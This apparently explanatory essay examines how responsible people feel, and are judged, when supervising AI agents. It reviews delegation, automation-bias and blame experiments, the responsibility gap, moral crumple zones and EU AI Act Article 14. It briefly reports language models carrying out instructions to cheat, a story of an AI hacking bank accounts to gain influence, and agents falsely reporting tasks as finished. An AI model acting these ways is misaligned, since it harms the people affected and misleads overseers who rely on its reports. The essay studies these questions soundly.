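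Many developers may not know about these obligations. Treude found that the documents are mostly long legal texts, and that providers rarely mention users' duties in the tools themselves. A developer may see the terms only when she creates an account, months before she approves a change that causes harm. A reminder next to the "accept" button would at least reach her while she could still read the code.

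OpenAI offers to cover certain claims against its business customers over what its models produce, but not if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant citation, filtering or safety features.

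## Whether felt responsibility changes what people do

A developer's sense of responsibility for an agent's code matters more to her employer if it affects how carefully she instructs the agent and checks its work. Terms of service bind her whether or not she feels responsible. Economists have studied what people do when they can hand an awkward decision to someone or something else, and psychologists have studied whether people monitor a machine more closely when they expect to be held accountable for the results.

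### Handing an unfair choice to another person

In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), students in Zurich played for money in groups of four. One player, the dictator, could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to himself or herself and a second player and 1 each to the two receivers. The dictator could also hand the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. One of the receivers could then pay a point to take up to 7 points away from the other players.

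Dictators who chose the unfair division themselves lost an average of 4.27 points. When they delegated and the second player chose the unfair division, dictators lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. When receivers could punish, 56% of dictators delegated, compared with 17% when receivers could not.

Most dictators who delegated may only have wanted to avoid punishment, which doesn't require feeling any less responsible. But six of 35 dictators (17%) delegated without any threat of punishment, even though they risked a fair division and gained no money by it. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that they wanted to avoid guilt or to keep a good opinion of themselves, though six people is a small number to generalize from.

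In another version, the dictator could delegate to a computerised die with a 40% chance of choosing the unfair division. Dictators lost 2.98 points when the die chose it and 4.64 when they chose it themselves. Delegating to the die therefore shifted some of the blame, but less than delegating to a person did.

Bartling and Fischbacher measure each player's responsibility as that player's share of the total rise in the probability of the unfair division caused by all players. Suppose the receivers expect an unfair division 40% of the time. The dictator raises this to 50% by delegating, and the second player's choice raises it to 100%. The dictator's share is 10 / (10 + 50), or 17%. A die doesn't count as a player, so a dictator who raises the probability by delegating to one bears all the responsibility.

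Unlike Douer and Meyer's formula, this measure takes into account the earlier decision to hand over the choice. It also predicted punishment better than the outcome alone or the players' intentions did. But its results for an AI agent differ greatly depending on whether people think of the agent as a player or as a die.

### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a task in which lying pays. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for each dot they reported, so reporting a 2 as a 6 gained them four cents. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a machine to report for them in one of three ways:

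- They wrote rules, entering the number to report for each of the six possible rolls.
- They chose training data from three sets of examples, in which the reports were all truthful, sometimes too high, or always 6.
- They set a goal on a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The first experiment had 597 participants, and those in the machine groups had to delegate. The second had 801, and those in the machine groups could either delegate or report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and the results for the machine groups cover only those who did.

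| How participants reported | Honest, roughly | 95% interval, first experiment | 95% interval, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| By writing rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| By choosing training data | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| By setting a goal | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

These differences are large, and they were almost the same whether or not people had to delegate. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the results for training data, because most people in a separate sample correctly predicted what the machine would do with each set. The dial results are harder to interpret because, if only the "maximize accuracy" end counts as honest, someone who set the dial at random would be honest one time in seven (14%), close to the observed rate. But the results held up when the researchers changed the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully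 prioritize profit", so the original wording was probably not the cause.

### Why the dishonesty doesn't prove that people felt less responsible

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to look dishonest to themselves or others. Someone who sets a dial to "maximize profit" never has to state that a 2 should become a 6. She could tell herself that the machine cheated and so feel less responsible, much as Bandura would predict. But she could also feel fully responsible and use the vague instruction as cover if anyone asks. The experiments don't separate these two kinds of deniability. The researchers asked participants many questions about their moral emotions but could not clearly interpret the answers.

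Vague instructions also make cheating less work. A participant who writes rules has to decide which false number to report for each roll, while one who sets a goal leaves that to the machine. Participants may also take a "maximize profit" setting on a dial as a sign that the researchers find cheating acceptable, and people who report their own rolls don't get that sign.

The comparison between writing rules and reporting in person avoids some of these problems. Rules leave nothing vague, yet honesty fell from 95% when people reported in person to 75% when they wrote rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Perhaps people find it easier to write one dishonest rule than to lie about each roll, or easier to lie when a machine delivers the lie. This comparison is the closest to the triage nurse's position, and it suggests that some people will write an explicit rule for a machine that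 they would not follow themselves.

People didn't seem to seek deniability. About half of participants delegated whichever method they had, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would do so when they could use training data or a goal. In other situations, people do avoid information that would make them feel responsible. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which people acting as lending officers often chose not to know why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another.

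Most people now instruct AI agents in ordinary language. When 390 participants did so in the die task, about a quarter asked for cheating, roughly the same share as among participants who wrote rules. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from a machine than from a person. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, participants intended machines to declare slightly less than human agents, 82.9% compared with 85.0%. So how people give instructions may matter more than whether a machine or a person receives them. Ordinary language can also be as vague as a dial. *Tempted to cheat*, an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives the example of asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

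Human agents were much more likely than the language models to refuse. The humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the models carried out about 60% to 95%. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and explicit prohibitions made them comply less often. If an agent does comply, nobody stops a person who gives careless or dishonest instructions.

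### Choosing to involve an AI

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025), participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code. About 35% of participants involved ChatGPT, and they gave the recipient significantly less. Vague instructions and saved effort cannot explain these results, because participants set the split themselves and involving ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer.

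To rule out effects of distance from the recipient, a control group followed the same procedure with an ordinary computer program instead of ChatGPT. People who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people use AI to make keeping more for themselves feel less wrong.

However, participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who already planned to keep more may have wanted an intermediary. Generous people were especially likely to involve the AI, which makes this explanation less likely. But the responsibility measure was about the AI, and a participant can think ChatGPT is partly responsible without feeling any less responsible herself. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment, dictators also did not become significantly more selfish when they shared the choice with a computer.

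Hüholt and Szech measured how responsible participants themselves felt when they could delegate a choice between two charities. In their second experiment, 27.8% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 18.3% when it was another participant. People who delegated rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than people who decided themselves, and the gap was 0.24 points wider if the delegate was an AI. This is the most direct link between delegation and felt responsibility in any of these experiments, but people who already cared less about the choice may have been more willing to delegate it.

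To test whether people delegate to escape responsibility, Hüholt and Szech made the choice hypothetical for some participants. Delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% when the choice was hypothetical to 29.7% when it was real, as they expected, but delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. If people delegated to escape responsibility, both rates should have risen.

Participants' stated reasons in the first experiment also suggest that avoiding responsibility was not the main motive for delegating to the AI. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would decide better and 19% wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. Hüholt and Szech suspect that people talk themselves into believing in the AI's ability, in which case the stated reasons would not show why they really delegated.

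### Accountability and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system didn't report it, or to follow a wrong recommendation even when other information contradicts it.

In *Automation*, a study for NASA, Skitka had 80 students do a simulated flying task with 100 events that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map, which students knew were always right. They still followed the aid an average of 3.92 times out of six. They did not think the aid was infallible, estimating on average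 that about 82% of its recommendations were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then found that students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these errors. In a later study, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. They made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless they were accountable for their performance.

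The results were less encouraging with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested trained pilots using airline-style cockpit automation. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may therefore improve supervision, even if an organisation can't produce the feeling by demanding it. But careful pilots may be more likely both to check the automation and to describe themselves as accountable, in which case the feeling itself may have no effect.

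### Tests with current AI systems

The newest experiments also give mixed results. In *When humans stop thinking* (2026), Le and Kunz report six experiments with 1,370 people on AI complacency, their term for neglecting to check what an AI has written. In the first, participants imagined working for a marketing agency that used AI to write posts for a clothing shop. The posts had to state the shop's opening hours, a collection service and free delivery on orders over $50. Participants with low accountability for checking the AI's work were more complacent and more likely to approve posts with errors.

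The high-accountability group expected to answer to a manager, but the researchers also told them they were responsible for thoroughly verifying everything the AI produced. This instruction could make people check the posts even if they felt no more responsible. Participants were also acting out a job in which their mistakes harmed nobody.

Le and Kunz also compared holding people accountable for the results of the job as a whole with holding them accountable for following the right process. Complacent people were less inclined to accept the AI's errors when they had to answer for results. A nurse who has to justify only her procedure may follow every step and still overlook a bad assignment. But if she has to answer for results, she could also be blamed for deaths that nobody could have prevented.

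Two other experiments found no benefit from stressing responsibility. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, telling people they were responsible for the final hiring decision did not reduce automation bias, but giving them several separate ratings of each candidate instead of one overall score helped. In Liu and Wu's experiment, a statement of full responsibility had no detectable effect on physicians' accuracy. But each group had only 24 physicians, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse to 10 points better, so a useful effect remains possible.

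The results may be mixed because telling someone she is responsible differs from making her justify her decisions. She can agree that she is responsible and then work as before, but if she expects to be questioned, she has a reason to look for answers beforehand. The pilots don't clearly fit this explanation, but they, like the physicians, may already have felt answerable.

Liu and Wu's reminders at moments of disagreement with the AI improved accuracy. Physicians who received them made initial diagnoses no better than anyone else's, but changed those diagnoses more often than physicians with full responsibility or no statement. Physicians who shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers also changed their diagnoses more often, but their accuracy did not improve. The reminders therefore seem to have helped physicians recognise *when* to change their minds, perhaps simply by making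 them pause.

Pausing to check also takes effort, and people may avoid it however responsible they feel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting them took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A hospital might gain more by letting nurses correct an assignment with one click than by reminding them of their duty. A registered experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), is testing whether people rely less on an AI when they must answer for its errors, and runs until December 2027.

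### The costs of feeling too responsible

A supervisor who feels strongly responsible may check more carefully, or she may only intervene more often. Suppose an agent assigns 100 patients and gets six wrong. An anxious nurse overrides 12 assignments, correcting four of the mistakes but changing eight assignments that were right. Now ten patients are in the wrong place instead of six. Researchers studying whether accountability improves supervision have to count both the errors people catch and the correct decisions they make wrong.

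People can do considerably worse when they distrust a good system. In Skitka's flying task, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, even though the aid sometimes misled them. A student who ignored the aid to avoid its errors would have lost that advantage. Douer and Meyer's overconfident students lost points in this way. The drone supervisors who felt least responsible saved the most drones, because their system never removed the right action.

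Feeling strongly responsible can also overload people. The health professionals in the triage study still wanted to make the decisions themselves even when they struggled to keep up. A nurse who feels answerable for every assignment may try to read all of them and have too little time left for the few that need her judgment.

Some people respond to the burden by delegating decisions. In Hüholt and Szech's second experiment, 41% of people who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. Participants rated the difficulty themselves, so it may not have caused them to delegate. Bartling and Fischbacher provide stronger evidence because they assigned the threat of punishment at random, and the threat more than tripled delegation. A hospital that punishes nurses for bad outcomes could therefore drive them to leave the hardest cases to the agent,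 even though those are the cases where the hospital most wants human judgment. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, though, the threat also raised the share of fair choices by whoever made the decision from 20% to 61%.

People may also make defensive decisions, choosing what is easiest to justify over what is best for the patient. If the hospital investigates only when a nurse overrides the agent, she is safest never overriding it. If it investigates only deaths at home, she is safest sending doubtful cases to a ward, even when another patient needs the bed more. Liu and Wu suggest that placing most of the liability on physicians could encourage defensive decisions about AI advice, but their experiment did not test this.

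Reminders that appear only when the person and the AI disagree may avoid some of these drawbacks. Physicians who received them also reported a lower mental load. Liu and Wu caution that people may start to ignore such reminders over time. The method depends on the physician making her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. A nurse who only watches assignments appear on a screen has not made a judgment, so the system has no disagreement to detect.

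## How others judge the supervisor, and whether the judgment is fair

Supervisors make defensive decisions because they expect other people to judge them. After a death, a manager, the family or a court will ask how responsible the supervisor was, and their answer may differ from her own.

### Watching someone use an automated aid

To compare the two points of view, Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, had 30 pairs of engineering students do the quality-control task from their earlier experiments. One student in each pair, the actor, classified items as intact or defective, with advice from a system that showed a red or green light. The other, the observer, sat behind the actor and watched the same screen without taking part. Each pair went through 100 items with a less accurate system and 100 with an accurate one.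 After each system, both students answered the same questions about how much the actor had contributed.

| | Less accurate system | Accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's predicted share | 69% | 12% |
| Actor's measured share | 81% | 49% |
| Actors' rating of their contribution, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the same contribution | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Actors and observers both recognised that the actor contributed less with the accurate system, but observers saw a smaller difference. At the end, actors said they had relied much more on the accurate system, while observers thought the actors had relied on it only slightly more.

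Douer and Meyer conclude that observers give the system too little weight. They compare this to the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. In earlier research in a factory control room, they found that managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified. They warn that managers may blame a user who was right to trust a good system.

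The students' ratings are weaker evidence for this warning than they seem. If we convert the 1-to-7 scale to percentages, with 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%, actors rated their contribution with the accurate system at 25% and observers rated the actors' contribution at 35%. The measured contribution was 49%, so the observers were closer. The conversion is rough because the students didn't answer in percentages, but it suggests that actors relied on the light less than they thought. The students also rated contribution, not blame, and a mistake lost only a point or two.

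The less accurate system was exactly as good as the students at telling the items apart, but actors rated their own ability higher than the system's. Observers who saw this system first tended to rate the system higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. So a user may blame the system for a run of errors while a bystander blames the user.

### A human paired with an AI

People who only read about a case can also hold the human more responsible because the partner is an AI. In the four lending experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, a total of 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system. An audit then found the team responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay.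 Participants did not know which member had made the error. They divided responsibility between the two on sliders, where 100 meant the human they were judging was entirely responsible.

| Experiment | Whom participants judged | Paired with an AI | Paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Themselves, in imagination | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Second, serious harm | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Second, minor harm | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
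| Third | Themselves, in imagination | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Fourth | Themselves, in imagination | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Fourth | An employee called Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The human received 7 to 13 points more when the partner was an AI. In the fourth experiment, participants judged themselves more leniently than they judged Jo, but having an AI partner made about the same difference to both judgments. People who imagined themselves in the role did not shift blame onto the AI, although the story allowed them to.

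The researchers propose that people think of an AI as working within limits set by others, and so assume that the human was the one who could question or overrule a decision. In the second experiment, participants did see the human as having more autonomy when the partner was an AI. Statistically, this accounted for about 5 points of the average 12-point rise in responsibility. But participants rated responsibility first and autonomy afterwards, on similar sliders, so they may have adjusted the second rating to fit the first. The researchers also tested whether working with an AI threatens people's self-worth, and whether people excuse an AI because they think it has less of a mind, but neither explained the effect.

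The slider results may have a simpler explanation. Suppose a participant feels moderately responsible whoever her partner is, but thinks a machine can't be responsible for anything. She would put the slider near the middle with a colleague and closer to herself with an AI, even though she feels equally responsible in both cases. When the dictators studied by Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) rated their own responsibility on a separate scale, having a machine partner made no significant difference.

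### When the agent chooses the means

The lending stories include few details about how the AI works. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described the AI's part in detail and found that people often blame it more than its user. About 160 people each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system steals money by hacking bank accounts. In the first, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking. In the second, the user only asks it to make money, and it chooses hacking. In the third, the AI decides for itself that money would give it more influence, and then chooses hacking. Participants rated the user and the AI separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

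| What the AI chooses | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The goal and the means | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Ratings of the user fell sharply when the AI chose the means, but hardly changed further when it also chose the goal. Even then, users got about 49 points of blame for a crime they had neither ordered nor wanted. The two blame ratings added up to well over 100 in every version, so participants given separate scales did not divide up a fixed amount of blame.

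Autonomy may not explain the drop, because the user orders a crime in the first version and does nothing wrong in the others. In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people on cases from driving, medicine and the military. Blame depended on who had broken a norm, not on whether that was a human or a machine. If that holds for triage, outsiders will blame the nurse mainly for bad rules, however much the agent decides for itself.

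Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both did the same thing. When the story included the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of a cause, but their view of the AI didn't change. How much outsiders blame a nurse may therefore depend on whether they are told about the company that built the agent. The sliders in the lending study had no option for a third party such as the developer.

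The two sets of experiments conflict less than they first appear to. Readers who know only that a bank uses "an AI system" may picture a constrained tool and assume the human had discretion. Readers who learn that the AI chose its own methods blame it more. The lending researchers suggest that their effect might reverse if an AI had broad delegated authority. How autonomous an AI appears may also matter. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave an autonomous robot more blame or credit even when its autonomy did not directly contribute to the task.

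### In the loop or on the loop

Lay people seem to care little whether a supervisor is in the loop, on the loop or out of it, though the distinction matters greatly to specialists. The conference abstract *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments with 780 people, who read about an AI triage system that wrongly gives a patient low priority, so that the patient dies. Each version of the story put a nurse in one of these three positions.

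Participants held the nurse about equally responsible whether she was in the loop or on the loop. Their ratings of her differed greatly when she was out of the loop (Cohen's d above 1.39, where 0.8 counts as large). Ratings of the hospital's board and IT staff followed the same pattern, with smaller differences. Ratings of the AI system did not change.

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that people held a supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the AI worked under supervision than when it was completely autonomous. They held everyone else connected with the AI more responsible when it was autonomous.

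Lay judges may be right to treat approving and overriding alike. A nurse who could have stopped the assignment had a chance to save the patient, just as a nurse who had to approve it did. But this holds only if the override works in practice, and a reader told that the nurse "can intervene when necessary" will probably picture someone with enough time to read the case.

The second experiment suggests that readers don't look closely at such conditions. It varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When the system did not meet them, participants changed their ratings of the IT staff and the board, but not of the nurse.

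### Why readers can't stand in for supervisors

Readers' ratings are good evidence of how much responsibility other people attribute to a supervisor, because a manager or a newspaper reader also learns about a case from an account of it, though a court will hear far more detail. The ratings are poor evidence of how responsible supervisors feel, even when researchers ask readers to imagine being the supervisor.

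Readers of a written scenario can learn from it that the nurse set the rules, that the agent followed them and that a man died as a result. The health professionals in van der Waa and colleagues' study had also set rules, through a questionnaire, but none of them saw it as a way to control the agent. Readers also can't experience what made those professionals feel detached, such as patients going past too quickly for anyone to read about them, and they can't grow tired of the task or used to it.

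Imagining an error is different from having made one. A reader who accepts 56% of the responsibility for an imaginary loan loses nothing, and may like seeing herself as someone who admits mistakes. Someone who faces disciplinary action has a reason to protect herself, and someone who has met the patient may feel guilt that no reader would predict. Watching closely also differs from acting, since Douer and Meyer's observers saw every decision and still judged the actors' contribution differently from the actors themselves. The lending experiments therefore don't contradict the triage study. They asked people to divide responsibility for a joint decision, while the professionals in the triage study described how it felt to watch an agent decide alone.

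### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that when an autonomous system does harm, it may be wrong to hold anyone responsible, even if people do blame the supervisor. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) traces this argument to Andreas Matthias, who wrote in 2004 about machines that learn while they are in use. On this argument, people are to blame only for what they can control to some extent. A learning machine's behaviour changes over time and is hard to predict, so its designers, owners and users may lack the necessary control. Blaming the machine makes little sense either, so there may be no one to blame, which Matthias called a responsibility gap.

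In the best-known example, which Robert Sparrow gave in 2007, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned, and it acts for reasons of its own. Sparrow argues that blaming the programmer or the commanding officer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He thinks the aircraft can't be responsible either, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine can't suffer. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

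Kneer and Christen gave a version of this story to 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. General Smith sends out an aircraft to bomb a factory, and its pilot, either a human or an AI system, attacks surrendering soldiers instead. The average responsibility people assigned to the general and pilot together was about the same whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but still rated it above the middle of the scale on average, and they held the general more responsible when he had sent an AI. If they had recognised a gap, they should have held nobody responsible when the pilot was an AI.

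Matthias and Sparrow argued about what is fair, not what people think, so this doesn't refute them. It does point to a practical danger that the philosopher John Danaher has described. If people want someone to punish and nobody deserves it, they may punish the wrong person, and companies may learn to shift blame onto their machines.

One reply to the gap argument is that people can be responsible for what they did before the harm. A hospital board that introduces an agent can predict that it will misjudge some patients, even if the board can't predict which ones. If the board had no good reason to take that risk, or took no precautions, familiar standards of recklessness and negligence apply. *In the loop, out of sync* cites Köhler and colleagues for the view that these standards cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. Sparrow's comparison with parents is also weaker here, because parents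 have no right to run an adult child's life, whereas a hospital can restrict the agent's work or withdraw it at any time.

Sven Nyholm bases responsibility on the relationship between the person and the machine. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* explains his view using the example of a self-driving car. The car may do most of the work, but people set its goals and start, supervise and manage what it does. Nyholm regards this as an unequal collaboration in which the human is in charge and should answer for the outcome. A nurse could therefore become responsible for the assignments by giving instructions or accepting a supervisory role, even if she made none of them herself.

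This reply works well for a driver who chooses the destination and can take the wheel, but less well for a hospital employee whose manager adds "supervises the agent" to her job description. She did not set the agent's goals, may not be able to stop it, and may have accepted the role only to keep her job. The hospital started and managed the agent's work, so Nyholm's own criteria suggest that the hospital is responsible.

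Kneer and Christen describe four responsibility gaps that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish. One concerns blame, and two concern the difficulty of getting explanations. Felt responsibility matters most for the fourth, the active responsibility gap, which arises when people who design or use AI are not aware, capable or motivated enough to meet their obligations. A supervisor who feels that the patients aren't her concern may stop looking out for them, and knowing whom to blame afterwards would not solve that problem.

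### Blame for systems that people barely control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish sees the opposite danger. She argues that when a system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame despite having had little control over it. She calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the human operator absorbs blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

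*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* tests this idea. Participants rated how responsible a driver, her automated car and its manufacturer each were for an accident. They also judged how aware of the situation she would be and whether she could take control successfully. They blamed the driver even when she could not reasonably have prevented the crash. Similarly, readers' ratings of the nurse in *In the loop, out of sync* did not depend on whether the system met the conditions for meaningful control.

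The theories of the gap and the crumple zone are compatible, because Sparrow claims that nobody deserves the blame and Elish claims that somebody gets it anyway. But they differ on whether naming a supervisor is a remedy. Giving a nurse formal responsibility for the agent would appear to close the gap, but if she had no real power, doing so would only create a crumple zone. Terms of service that make users responsible for checking an agent's work can have the same effect.

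Outsiders may sometimes blame the nearest human too little. Kneer and Christen's participants held a general less responsible for an AI pilot's crime than they held a human pilot for the same crime. This judgment may have been too lenient if the general knew the weapon was unpredictable when he sent it out.

### What the AI Act requires

European law tries to ensure that supervisors have some real power. Article 14 of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as it stood in July 2026, covers high-risk AI systems. It requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to

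- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The autonomous triage design would probably fail this test if it were a real product, since participants could not change any assignment. An emergency switch that shuts down the whole agent would let people stop it but not override individual decisions. The article does not require people to approve every decision. It requires two competent people to separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

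Article 14 concerns what supervisors are able to do. It doesn't require them to feel responsible, so a nurse could have all five abilities and still think the agent is responsible for the assignments. It also doesn't determine who is to blame when oversight fails.

These requirements do not apply yet. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI that counts as high-risk because of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or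 not their design changes.

### Agents that act faster than people can review

Being able to override decisions is of little use if there are too many to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that agents produce plans, actions and results faster than users can meaningfully review them. Users who must keep approving steps develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Yet the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, because developers tell them to check the agent's work without giving them the means to do it well.

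Baum and colleagues think that better screens can't fully solve this problem. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every reply, the agent is of little use to her. If she only looks at overall patterns afterwards, she may discover too late that it has declined so many meetings with one student that he no longer has a supervisor. Each refusal was trivial, so the harm became visible only when someone looked at them together.

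They propose that she do most of her supervising before and after the agent works. Beforehand, she writes down its purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must ask her. Afterwards, she reads its records and revises these instructions. Under this scheme, she is at fault if she forgot to protect students' supervision in her instructions or never read the records. If the agent ignored sound instructions because of how its provider built it, the provider is answerable. People in the two triage studies couldn't revise their rules this way, so neither study shows how responsible the scheme would make people feel.

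The scheme depends on reliable records, but Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. The scheme also takes time, and an employer's policies may dictate much of what she can write. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the documents could become "oversight theatre", which satisfies an auditor without changing what the agent does. They conclude that organisations should wait to use a high-risk agent until people can inspect and correct it properly.

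*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* puts more weight on supervision while the agent is running, because nobody can list every possible failure in advance. It recommends deliberate pauses that make users think, and shift rotation to keep supervisors attentive. Baum and colleagues also allow live intervention, but mainly when a condition set beforehand calls for it. They argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14. The main difficulty is the requirement that supervisors be able to override the output "in any particular situation", since an action may have irreversible effects before anyone learns of it. Whether the approach complies will depend largely on what regulators consider proportionate.

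### When feeling no responsibility is a mistake

A nurse who doesn't feel responsible for the man's death may believe that she didn't choose to send him home, that she couldn't have prevented it, or that she owes nobody an explanation. Some of these beliefs can be true while others are false, so her feeling can be only partly accurate.

If the nurse had a working override and enough time to read his file, she is wrong to think the decision was none of her business. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that users may be too quick to pass responsibility to an AI, especially one that seems authoritative or human. They can then excuse a harmful outcome by thinking "the system decided". The nurse would be making this mistake if she skipped his file because the agent is usually right.

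If the hospital wrote the rules and gave her no override, she is right that the assignment wasn't her decision. She may still have had a duty to report a pattern of bad assignments if she noticed one. An override that expires before she can read the file hardly makes the decision hers, but outsiders who hear that she "could have intervened" will probably judge her more harshly.

The nurse who wrote the rules is the hardest case. She is right that she never decided anything about this man, but if she wrote the rules freely and could have tested and revised them, she is wrong to conclude that she has nothing to explain. Baum and colleagues would disagree with Shoemaker about whether she owes an explanation if she could not have foreseen the harm, but on either view she deserves blame only if she was at fault.

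By these standards, the health professionals in van der Waa and colleagues' study were largely right not to feel responsible for the autonomous agent's decisions, because they had so little control over those decisions. They were still responsible for the priorities they had chosen, such as favouring patients by profession. But the researchers had told them they were responsible for the agent's behaviour as a whole, which was less accurate than the participants' own sense of their responsibility.

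People can also feel too responsible. A nurse who cannot override an AI agent's decision may blame herself for a death she could not have prevented, particularly if her manager and the newspapers blame her too. A hospital that wants her to feel responsible should first give her the time and power to change what happens, because without them she is not responsible.
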